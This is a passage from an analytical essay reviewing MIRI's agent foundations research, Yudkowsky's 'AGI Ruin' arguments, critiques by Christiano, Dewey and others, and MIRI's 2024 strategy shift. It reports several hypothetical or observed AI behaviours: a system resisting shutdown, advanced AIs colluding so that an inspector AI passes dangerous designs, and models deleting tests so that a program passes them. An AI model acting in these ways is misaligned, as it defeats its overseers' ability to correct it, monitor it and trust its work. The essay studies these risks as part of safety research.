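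In point 38, Yudkowsky doesn't say whether he counts MIRI as part of the field. He describes the field as people who choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, which doesn't fit his defense of MIRI in April for refusing to pick "easy irrelevant fake problems". In point 42, he makes no exception for MIRI, which had been looking for a new plan since 2020.

In the list, Yudkowsky gave no verdict on logical uncertainty, naturalized induction or the Löbian obstacle, but he included the idea behind one of MIRI's successes among the dangers. Some people hope to keep AIs in check by having one inspect another's work, but Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently advanced AIs could reason about each other's code and cooperate, much as two FairBots do. For example, a system that designs nanotechnology could commit to sharing half the universe with any inspector that lets its designs through.

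### Corrigibility and the arithmetic analogy

Soares and Fallenstein had already assumed in 2014 that a capable agent would by default resist changes to itself. Yudkowsky's favourite illustration is a machine sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stay switched on because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". The agenda treated this as an incentive that the right preferences might remove. By 2021 he was calling corrigibility "anti-natural", meaning that it conflicts with the kind of reasoning that makes a system capable in the first place. The argument goes roughly like this:

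1. A system that can solve hard, unfamiliar problems does so by searching for actions that lead to a given result. Yudkowsky calls this consequentialism, which here has nothing to do with the moral theory.
2. Shutdown gets in the way of almost any result. Accepting it is therefore an exception to the pattern that the system follows everywhere else.
3. Training can teach an exception. Yudkowsky compared this to training a system on arithmetic until it has picked up the general rules, and then getting it to say that 222 + 222 = 555.
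4. The exception may hold on problems that resemble the training examples. On very different problems the general rules still work, and the exception very probably breaks.
5. A superintelligent system will meet very different problems. If the exception breaks then, nobody will be left to retrain it.

Ngo tried to separate the planning from the danger by imagining an AI that only works out plans for hypothetical situations and writes them down. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be somewhat safer, but argued that if somebody described the real world to it as its hypothetical situation, it would become the dangerous system without any internal change. He thought the danger lay in the search for plans that work, whoever carries them out.

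Ngo also thought that obedience was as plausible a goal for an AI as making paperclips, and that enough training data rewarding obedience might make it about as strong as the human survival instinct. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness. Evolution selected only for fitness, yet people don't pursue it. Ngo answered that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have aimed them at it. This seems a fair reply, since an advanced AI would presumably know what obedience is, but it doesn't show that training would make the AI care about obedience.

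The arithmetic analogy also has a weakness. The sum 222 + 222 = 555 contradicts the rules of arithmetic, so a system that knows the rules has a reason to drop it. A preference for accepting shutdown doesn't contradict any fact. *AGI Ruin* itself points out that reality corrects false beliefs but is compatible with a wide range of goals. The analogy holds only if there is no good way to fit such a preference into an agent that pursues its goals competently. MIRI's failure to find one is evidence for this, but not proof.

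Soares and colleagues had suggested in 2015 that the problem might be solved by giving up utility maximisation. Yudkowsky said that people who watch the attempts fail tend to propose the same thing, an agent that is good at getting results but has no explicit utilities. He thought they were wrong to blame the notation. In his view, whatever makes the agent good at getting results would bring the difficulty back, because utility theory only describes what competent behaviour has in common. If he is right, MIRI's failure on a toy problem is evidence about capable systems in general. But that conclusion depends heavily on an argument he had not managed to get across. He said that he had tried to explain it once or twice in writing without success, and that he didn't know which exercises would teach it.

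Another way to deal with shutdown is to build a system that never needs correcting because its goals are exactly what people would want on reflection. Yudkowsky considered this even less workable, since human values are too complicated to teach correctly on a first attempt. The 2014 agenda had included research on both approaches.

### What a theorem would have to say

In the agenda, MIRI hoped that theory would eventually help designers justify their confidence in a real system. In the September chat, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro defended a more ambitious version of this hope. He wanted hardware that would run AI software only after checking a proof that the software met safety constraints. A verifier of about 500 lines of code could already quickly check all 38,000 theorems in a library called Metamath, and an early AI prover had proved 56% of them.

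Yudkowsky objected, "What kind of theorem? What the heck would it say?" A system such as MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, consists largely of huge arrays of numbers set by training. Engineers can prove limits on the rounding errors that arise when a computer multiplies those numbers, and Omohundro noted that this typically reduces efficiency by only a factor of two. But such a theorem doesn't show whether the system is trying to harm anyone. Better provers would not help, because nobody could say what they should prove.

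Omohundro answered with the example of a robot butler that must not leave the house. Its designers would need to formally describe the robot's position and the property's boundary, which is a more careful version of what engineers write anyway. That seems right for a boundary, but it is much harder to see how to formally describe "does not manipulate its owner". Yudkowsky agreed that more readable systems would be welcome, but he expected any concepts a machine learned for itself to be unlabeled, match human concepts badly and describe the world only approximately. A proof that the system pursues a certain goal within its own model would not show that the goal corresponds to what people intended.

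This is the agenda's diamond problem applied to trained networks. *AGI Ruin* also extends the agenda's camera problem to systems trained, as current ones are, on sensor readings and rewards. On this point, Yudkowsky still held the same view of what was missing. But Soares and Fallenstein had wanted the theory to come before the designs, and by 2021 developers were producing designs without it.

Readers of the published chat disagreed about how much follows from Yudkowsky's argument. One, who had researched software verification, supported him with a bet, offering $1,000 for a proof, by the end of 2022, of how far the smallest possible change to one pixel could shift the output of a standard network that recognises handwritten digits. Another pointed out that support vector machines, an older kind of learning program, are also arrays of numbers, and that researchers have a fairly good theory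 of them. This reader thought researchers still lacked a satisfactory model of what an agent is and what it means for one to be aligned. If so, the difficulty of proving theorems is a reason to do more agent foundations research.

The agenda had aimed at very high confidence, but in *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky said he would accept a powerful, useful AGI that had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, whatever method its builders had used to get there. He was not asking for proof, and he thought even this lower standard was out of reach on the current course.

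### General ability without much insight

The agenda had acknowledged that heuristics nobody understands might be enough to produce a superintelligence. By 2021 Yudkowsky thought the evidence pointed further in that direction than he had expected. In 2008 he had debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought systems would need separate training for many specialised fields. Yudkowsky had argued that they would generalise more, but he had also expected fast progress to depend on AIs improving themselves. Then OpenAI built GPT-3, a language model that generalised more widely than even he had predicted. He called it "very unpleasantly surprising" how little architectural complexity this took.

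Yudkowsky did not think simply enlarging GPT-3 would produce AGI. He described GPT-3 as a mass of memorised shallow patterns. He expected a dangerous system to look more like MuZero, which can search further ahead when it has more computing power. He called this a suspicion and said he could be wrong.

The surprise mattered to the agenda mostly because of time. If developers can create general intelligence without understanding it, they have no practical need to wait for a theory. The surprise also affects which theory is urgent. Vingean reflection and the Löbian obstacle concern an agent that designs its own successors. If a system can become dangerous just because people give it more computing power, they need to know what it is trying to do before they need to know how it would judge a successor. Yudkowsky didn't draw this conclusion in the chat, but it seems to follow.

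Ngo instead thought that Yudkowsky had been wrong about self-improvement because he deferred too much to one very abstract idea, and that he was probably making the same mistake about consequentialism. Yudkowsky replied that this might be what it feels like to fail to grasp an abstraction. But he conceded that he had perhaps missed something in 2008 by arguing with Hanson instead of asking how he could be wrong in either direction. On balance, the exchange strengthens Ngo's case, since the surprise that made Yudkowsky more pessimistic could also be a reason to trust his theory of intelligence less.

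### From "unsolved" to "out of reach in time"

MIRI's failure to solve the shutdown problem is good evidence that the problem isn't easy. It is much weaker evidence about what thousands of researchers might find, because only a small group worked on shutdown, alongside many other things, before coming away without a formula. In the April post, Yudkowsky wrote that before MIRI tried, nobody could be sure that a serious effort wouldn't be enough, and that somebody had to make one "in case that was all it took". He thought that a world likely to survive would have moved half of its future string theorists into alignment.

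He also said he was not calling anything impossible in principle. He thought that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple methods that really work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared this to a change in how engineers build neural networks. For decades most networks used sigmoids, complicated functions that pass training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers later switched to a function that returns the larger of its input and zero, which worked far better. If alignment is like this, a few years of failed attempts are weak evidence that no simple answer exists.

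Several further claims support the view that it is "out of reach in time." The most important is that people get only one try with a system powerful enough to kill them. Experiments on weaker systems help only to the extent that the same problems appear there, and Yudkowsky expected that many would not. He accepted that researchers could provoke some of these problems early if they foresaw them, but he doubted that anyone would foresee all the dangerous ones.

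The deadline is less clear than his tone suggests. In the chat, he mostly discussed the period after the first AGI, when he expected competitors to catch up within three months to two years. The participants said little about when the first AGI would arrive, so MIRI cited an estimate from Soares in its introduction to the transcript. He gave about an 85% chance of AGI by 2070, which is compatible with several more decades of research.

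Yudkowsky's claim that nobody else was making enough progress depends heavily on his own judgement. He gave a plausible reason why many safety papers would be trivial, but no count or review of them. He also wrote in the April post that if a plan for a complicated, untested domain seems to have a 40% chance of working, its real chance is zero. He was thinking of fields like rocketry and computer security, where surprises usually make things worse. The warning is reasonable, but by that standard hardly any early research, including MIRI's, could count as progress.

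The research also does not fully explain his pessimism. Soares reportedly said in 2014, the year he co-wrote the agenda, that there was only a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Yudkowsky recalled working hardest when humanity's chances seemed closer to 50%, so his view had moved further than Soares's. A colleague described both men as going from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier". Others at MIRI were less certain of disaster. Five of its researchers answered a survey in about 2021, and three put the risk at 66% or 70%, while the other two put it at 96% and 98%.

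## Why the work fell short: rival explanations, and the research since 2022

Nobody involved says that MIRI's research produced a way to align a superintelligent system, but people disagree about why it didn't. MIRI's leaders mostly blame the difficulty of the problems and the shortage of time. Outside reviewers doubted from early on that the theory would help with real systems. Some supporters think MIRI gave up on it too soon.

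### How hard the problems were

When MIRI explained its new strategy in January 2024, it wrote that people understood far too little about aligning smarter-than-human systems, and that nobody, including MIRI, had made much progress relative to what was needed. It did not say it had chosen the wrong problems. The shutdown problem is probably the best support for MIRI's view. Soares and colleagues had reduced it to one button and two actions, and MIRI still found no formula that solved it.

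In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, published two weeks after *AGI Ruin*, Christiano (2022) questioned how much MIRI's failure shows. He agreed with much of *AGI Ruin*, including that many safety projects make no progress on the key difficulties. But he thought Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment is so hard came largely from Yudkowsky's own experience of working on it, and that society had spent very little effort on the problem. He also thought MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve, so its failure to find a formula for corrigibility was "not much evidence that corrigibility is 'unworkable.'"

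Christiano had worked with MIRI on program cooperation and reflective oracles, so he knew its abilities fairly well. But Yudkowsky also argued that accepting shutdown conflicts with the reasoning that makes a system capable, and that argument doesn't depend on MIRI's skill. Christiano called Yudkowsky's reasoning about this "too sloppy to get to correct conclusions", but he stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them. So the difficulty of alignment remains about as uncertain as Christiano said it was, and the agenda's own problems may be easier than MIRI's results suggest.

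### What the reviewers thought in 2016

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, had looked for a different kind of weakness in 2016. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, all on highly reliable agent design. Four were on logical uncertainty and one was on systems that reason about computations like their own. Technical advisers, including Christiano and Olah, reviewed the four of the five results that MIRI had written up, and so did seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

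The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, but one thought relatively few computer scientists could have written Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper about reflection in a theorem-proving program. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

The advisers' judgement about relevance was more damaging than the low output, which a larger or better-supervised team could have fixed. They generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, all the leading systems are built on deep learning, so that scenario looks like the one that matters.

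The review had weaknesses, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged several of them. It called its conclusion about relevance particularly tentative. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, was the most optimistic. Logical induction, the strongest result, was still unpublished and confidential, so no outside academic reviewed it.

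MIRI received $500,000. The funder had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it because of its doubts about the research. So the review also limited how much effort the agenda got, at least for a while.

Within about a year, a highly regarded machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. In February 2019 it recommended another $2,652,500 over two years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019). By then MIRI had moved most of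 its effort to engineering-heavy research, so the later grant is weak evidence of confidence in the 2014 agenda.

### Dewey's ten per cent

Daniel Dewey led the funder's work on technical AI safety and spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, began with the version of MIRI's case that he found most convincing:

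1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers therefore need that account before they build the system.

He agreed with MIRI that the existing theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. He mainly doubted whether a better theory would apply to real systems. He knew of no case of anyone using a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to fix a system or design a better one. AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor were close to what MIRI wanted, and neither seemed to have been much use in practice, although two accomplished researchers told him that AIXI had inspired them. A theorist might be able to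 describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, but the description might not help anyone understand how the network works or fails.

Dewey also noticed how few AI researchers supported the work. MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unusual style, which might have put people off. But academics had taken up two other MIRI proposals, corrigibility and value specification, so he doubted that style explained everything. He gave MIRI's decision theory as a counterexample, since few professional philosophers had taken it up even though he was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy.

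Given these two doubts, he estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned systems if they did little other alignment research. He then halved this estimate to 10% because he thought other research could probably serve the same purpose. Drawing on Christiano's writing, he instead favoured training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A rough idea of what people want would be enough for such a system to know that it should ask them and not manipulate them, so it wouldn't have to copy human judgement perfectly.

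Soares replied that MIRI did not expect each piece of theory to prevent one particular failure. It worked on logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world has to deal with it, and designers who understand that reasoning can better handle many kinds of failure. His example of a small early mistake with lasting effects was the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a method chosen in the early 1970s that was still causing security holes decades later. He also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory helps, because it mostly combined ideas that researchers already used. He thought probability theory was a better test, since Bayesian arguments are useful in modern machine learning.

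Another commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that his approach was also more concrete and so easier to criticise, and that many of its problems would come up for MIRI too. Logical inductors, for instance, have reliability problems much like those of trained networks.

Dewey's point about precedent still seems the strongest against the agenda. Basic theory can be useful, as Bayes shows, but that doesn't mean MIRI's would be. Still, Dewey wasn't dismissing the work when he put the figure at 10%. Few other funders were likely to support it, and he wanted MIRI to continue it at about its current size.

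### What the theory was supposed to do

The work fell short partly because people had different uses for the theory in mind. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) separated four arguments for the research and collected the objections to each.

| Argument | What the research should achieve | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Add something useful to safety, whether or not other research adds more | It may also speed up progress towards dangerous AI |
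| Deconfusion | Make people less confused about agents and reasoning, even without a precise theory | Other research may do this too, and a vague understanding may be too remote from real systems |
| Precise specification | Let people build at least one aligned system from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for a precise theory, or the theory may be too costly to apply |
| Prediction | Let people predict roughly what any AI system will do | The same as for precise specification |

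Precise specification requires a theory that lets people satisfactorily understand and predict how at least one system will act, while prediction requires a theory that does so for every system.

MIRI's researchers mostly argued for deconfusion. They compared aligning an AI without deconfusion to sending a rocket to the Moon before inventing calculus. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who had made the prediction argument, though some critics seemed to be answering it. Outside MIRI, the researcher John Wentworth was working towards that kind of prediction.

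The success of deep learning affects these arguments in different ways. A theory for building one good agent helps only if somebody builds that agent, and the leading developers are training networks instead. A theory that helped them directly would have to make predictions about systems that nobody designed in detail, which is the most demanding of the four aims. Deconfusion might still help, but it is hard to say in advance how, or to tell when it has failed.

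Rice and Manheim also expressed the case for prioritizing this research as a single logical formula. It requires that AI safety matters, that safety research on machine learning looks unpromising, and that at least one of the three stronger arguments works. Yudkowsky's low opinion of nearly all other safety research means he accepts the second condition. The formula doesn't include time, which was the reason MIRI gave for ending its support. Rice and Manheim did note, however, that critics were implicitly assuming the theory would be irrelevant if it arrived after superintelligence.

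### How MIRI ended its support

In December 2022 a MIRI employee wrote, with input from colleagues, that the organisation had no plan for solving alignment. MIRI knew of no research direction promising enough to concentrate on, but it was willing to fund the several that offered a little hope, wherever people were pursuing them.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In a poll the previous autumn, its researchers' median estimate of the time until AGI was nine years.

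By then, Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. This claim is stronger than saying that time ran short, because it implies that today's researchers would probably fail even with more time. At least one colleague disagreed with the new strategy and argued that MIRI could still contribute most through research. The colleague suggested that MIRI use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that could support regulation.

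MIRI (2024) announced in June that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they became increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Senior staff considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group with its own restricted funds under MIRI's legal and financial structure. MIRI decided to part ways with the team, while praising its "stellar work".

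It did not mention a shortage of money. At the end of 2024, MIRI projected that it would spend $5.6 million that year, within its range for the previous five years, and reported that it had not needed to raise funds for some time (MIRI, 2024).

### Whether it stopped too soon

One reader of the June announcement asked why MIRI, which was campaigning for a pause in AI development, would stop supporting research on problems that somebody would need to solve during the pause. A MIRI employee replied that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though the employee was personally glad that the research existed. MIRI still sponsored some other alignment work. The reply suggests that a shortage of time was only part of the reason MIRI ended its support, and that the leaders had come to share some of the reviewers' doubts about the approach.

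Another supporter drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that AI systems might soon be able to help with theoretical research and that people should have the theory ready for them to build on. After talking to the team, the supporter decided that its members would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work. No such organisation appeared quickly. A new group called AFFINE applied for money on behalf of several former members but received relatively little, and researchers mostly had to apply on their own.

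In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that the discussions leading to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and that he then spent time on grant and job applications. A little over a month after losing his job, he had no funding and set up a page where readers could support him directly. People inside and outside MIRI had told him to carry on with roughly the same research, and he mainly intended to do so.

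Demski's main programme, on what he called tiling agents, asked when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve properties such as those that keep it safe. The agent can easily copy a property into its successor, but trusting a successor smarter than itself is hard, which is the agenda's problem of Vingean reflection. He hoped the same results would show when people can justifiably trust an AI.

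He also thought MIRI's secrecy had slowed the research significantly, because secret work gets less feedback, though some people at MIRI disagreed. There had always been an idea at MIRI that if the researchers came up with something good enough, "something would happen", but he never knew what.

MIRI's staff have not disowned the research. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), one employee, giving a personal opinion, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. By contrast, the employee said, a push in 2020 and 2021 had resulted in essentially nothing. The praise concerns the team's influence on other thinkers, so it is compatible with Dewey's doubt that the theory would help anyone build a system. As examples of what donors had paid for more recently, the employee gave MIRI's governance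 research and Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Another employee, who left in early 2026 to work independently on alignment, said MIRI had never stopped doing technical research, but that this research was now a much smaller part of its work.

### Research outside MIRI

Researchers elsewhere have continued to work on related questions. Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote one of the five works that MIRI submitted for the 2016 review, released the paper "Ambiguous Online Learning" in June 2025, according to *Agent Foundations*, an index of posts on LessWrong.

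The gap between theory and real systems remains a common complaint. In one online exchange, a researcher in the field said the goal was a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future AI. A critic, who compared the field's method to that of string theory, asked to see such predictions and said the persistent failure to connect the idealised models to real systems was a reason to doubt their relevance. Dewey wrote something similar in 2017.

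The alternatives have also drawn criticism. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (August 2026), Ngo argued that alignment researchers had played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the previous decade. He wrote that a "pragmatic" style of alignment research had helped the three leading AGI companies push ahead in the name of safety. In a passage reproduced in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), he said that the community had given up clarity about AGI to conform to the concepts of machine learning.

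Dewey had counted learning from people's good fit with mainstream AI research as an advantage. If Ngo is right, that closeness also had a large drawback, which Dewey's 10% doesn't account for. That would make the decision to favour other research look worse, but it wouldn't make the theory more likely to have worked. One critic of Ngo recalled that the early community's supposed clarity had included a plan to build a safe AI with a small team and potentially just one philosopher.

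### *AGI Ruin* four years later

In April 2026 a LessWrong writer who was not an alignment researcher compared *AGI Ruin* with the AI systems of the day. The writer still agreed with most of its points but thought that four years of progress had fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. To the writer, much of the argument seemed to rest on vague phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", which left it unclear when the dangers would begin. The writer did not assess Yudkowsky's points about the state of safety research.

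Part of this reassessment was about corrigibility. By then, AI agents could understand the argument that a goal-directed system will resist correction, yet they generally complied when users changed their instructions mid-task. One reader replied that current systems are not very coherent and may start to resist as they become more coherent.

The agents' behaviour is some evidence that training can produce useful obedience without a formula, but it tests little of what Soares and colleagues asked for in 2015. A user who redirects a coding task learns almost nothing about whether the agent has an incentive to cause or prevent its own shutdown, or whether its successors would obey the shutdown button.

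Readers also argued about the agenda's camera problem, which is how to give a system goals about the world and not just about its own inputs. One said that no publicly known training method gives good reason to expect goals about the world. Another offered, as a small piece of counter-evidence, that newer models asked to make a program pass its tests deleted the tests less often than earlier models had. That might mean developers had learned to direct a model's goals towards working software, or only that they had made the problem less visible. The second reader leaned towards the more hopeful interpretation but agreed that nobody had a reliable way to choose what a model's goals are about.

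The longest dispute was about whether AI could do the missing research itself. The April writer thought that companies could train models specifically for safety tasks, such as catching other models that cheat in training. A critic answered that the models of that spring were much worse at conceptual research than at programming, and that the only known way to improve them much at one kind of work was to improve them at nearly everything. Another reader disagreed, saying that the published results on automating safety research were already stronger than those on automating capabilities research. The critic replied that the safety results were not central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence.
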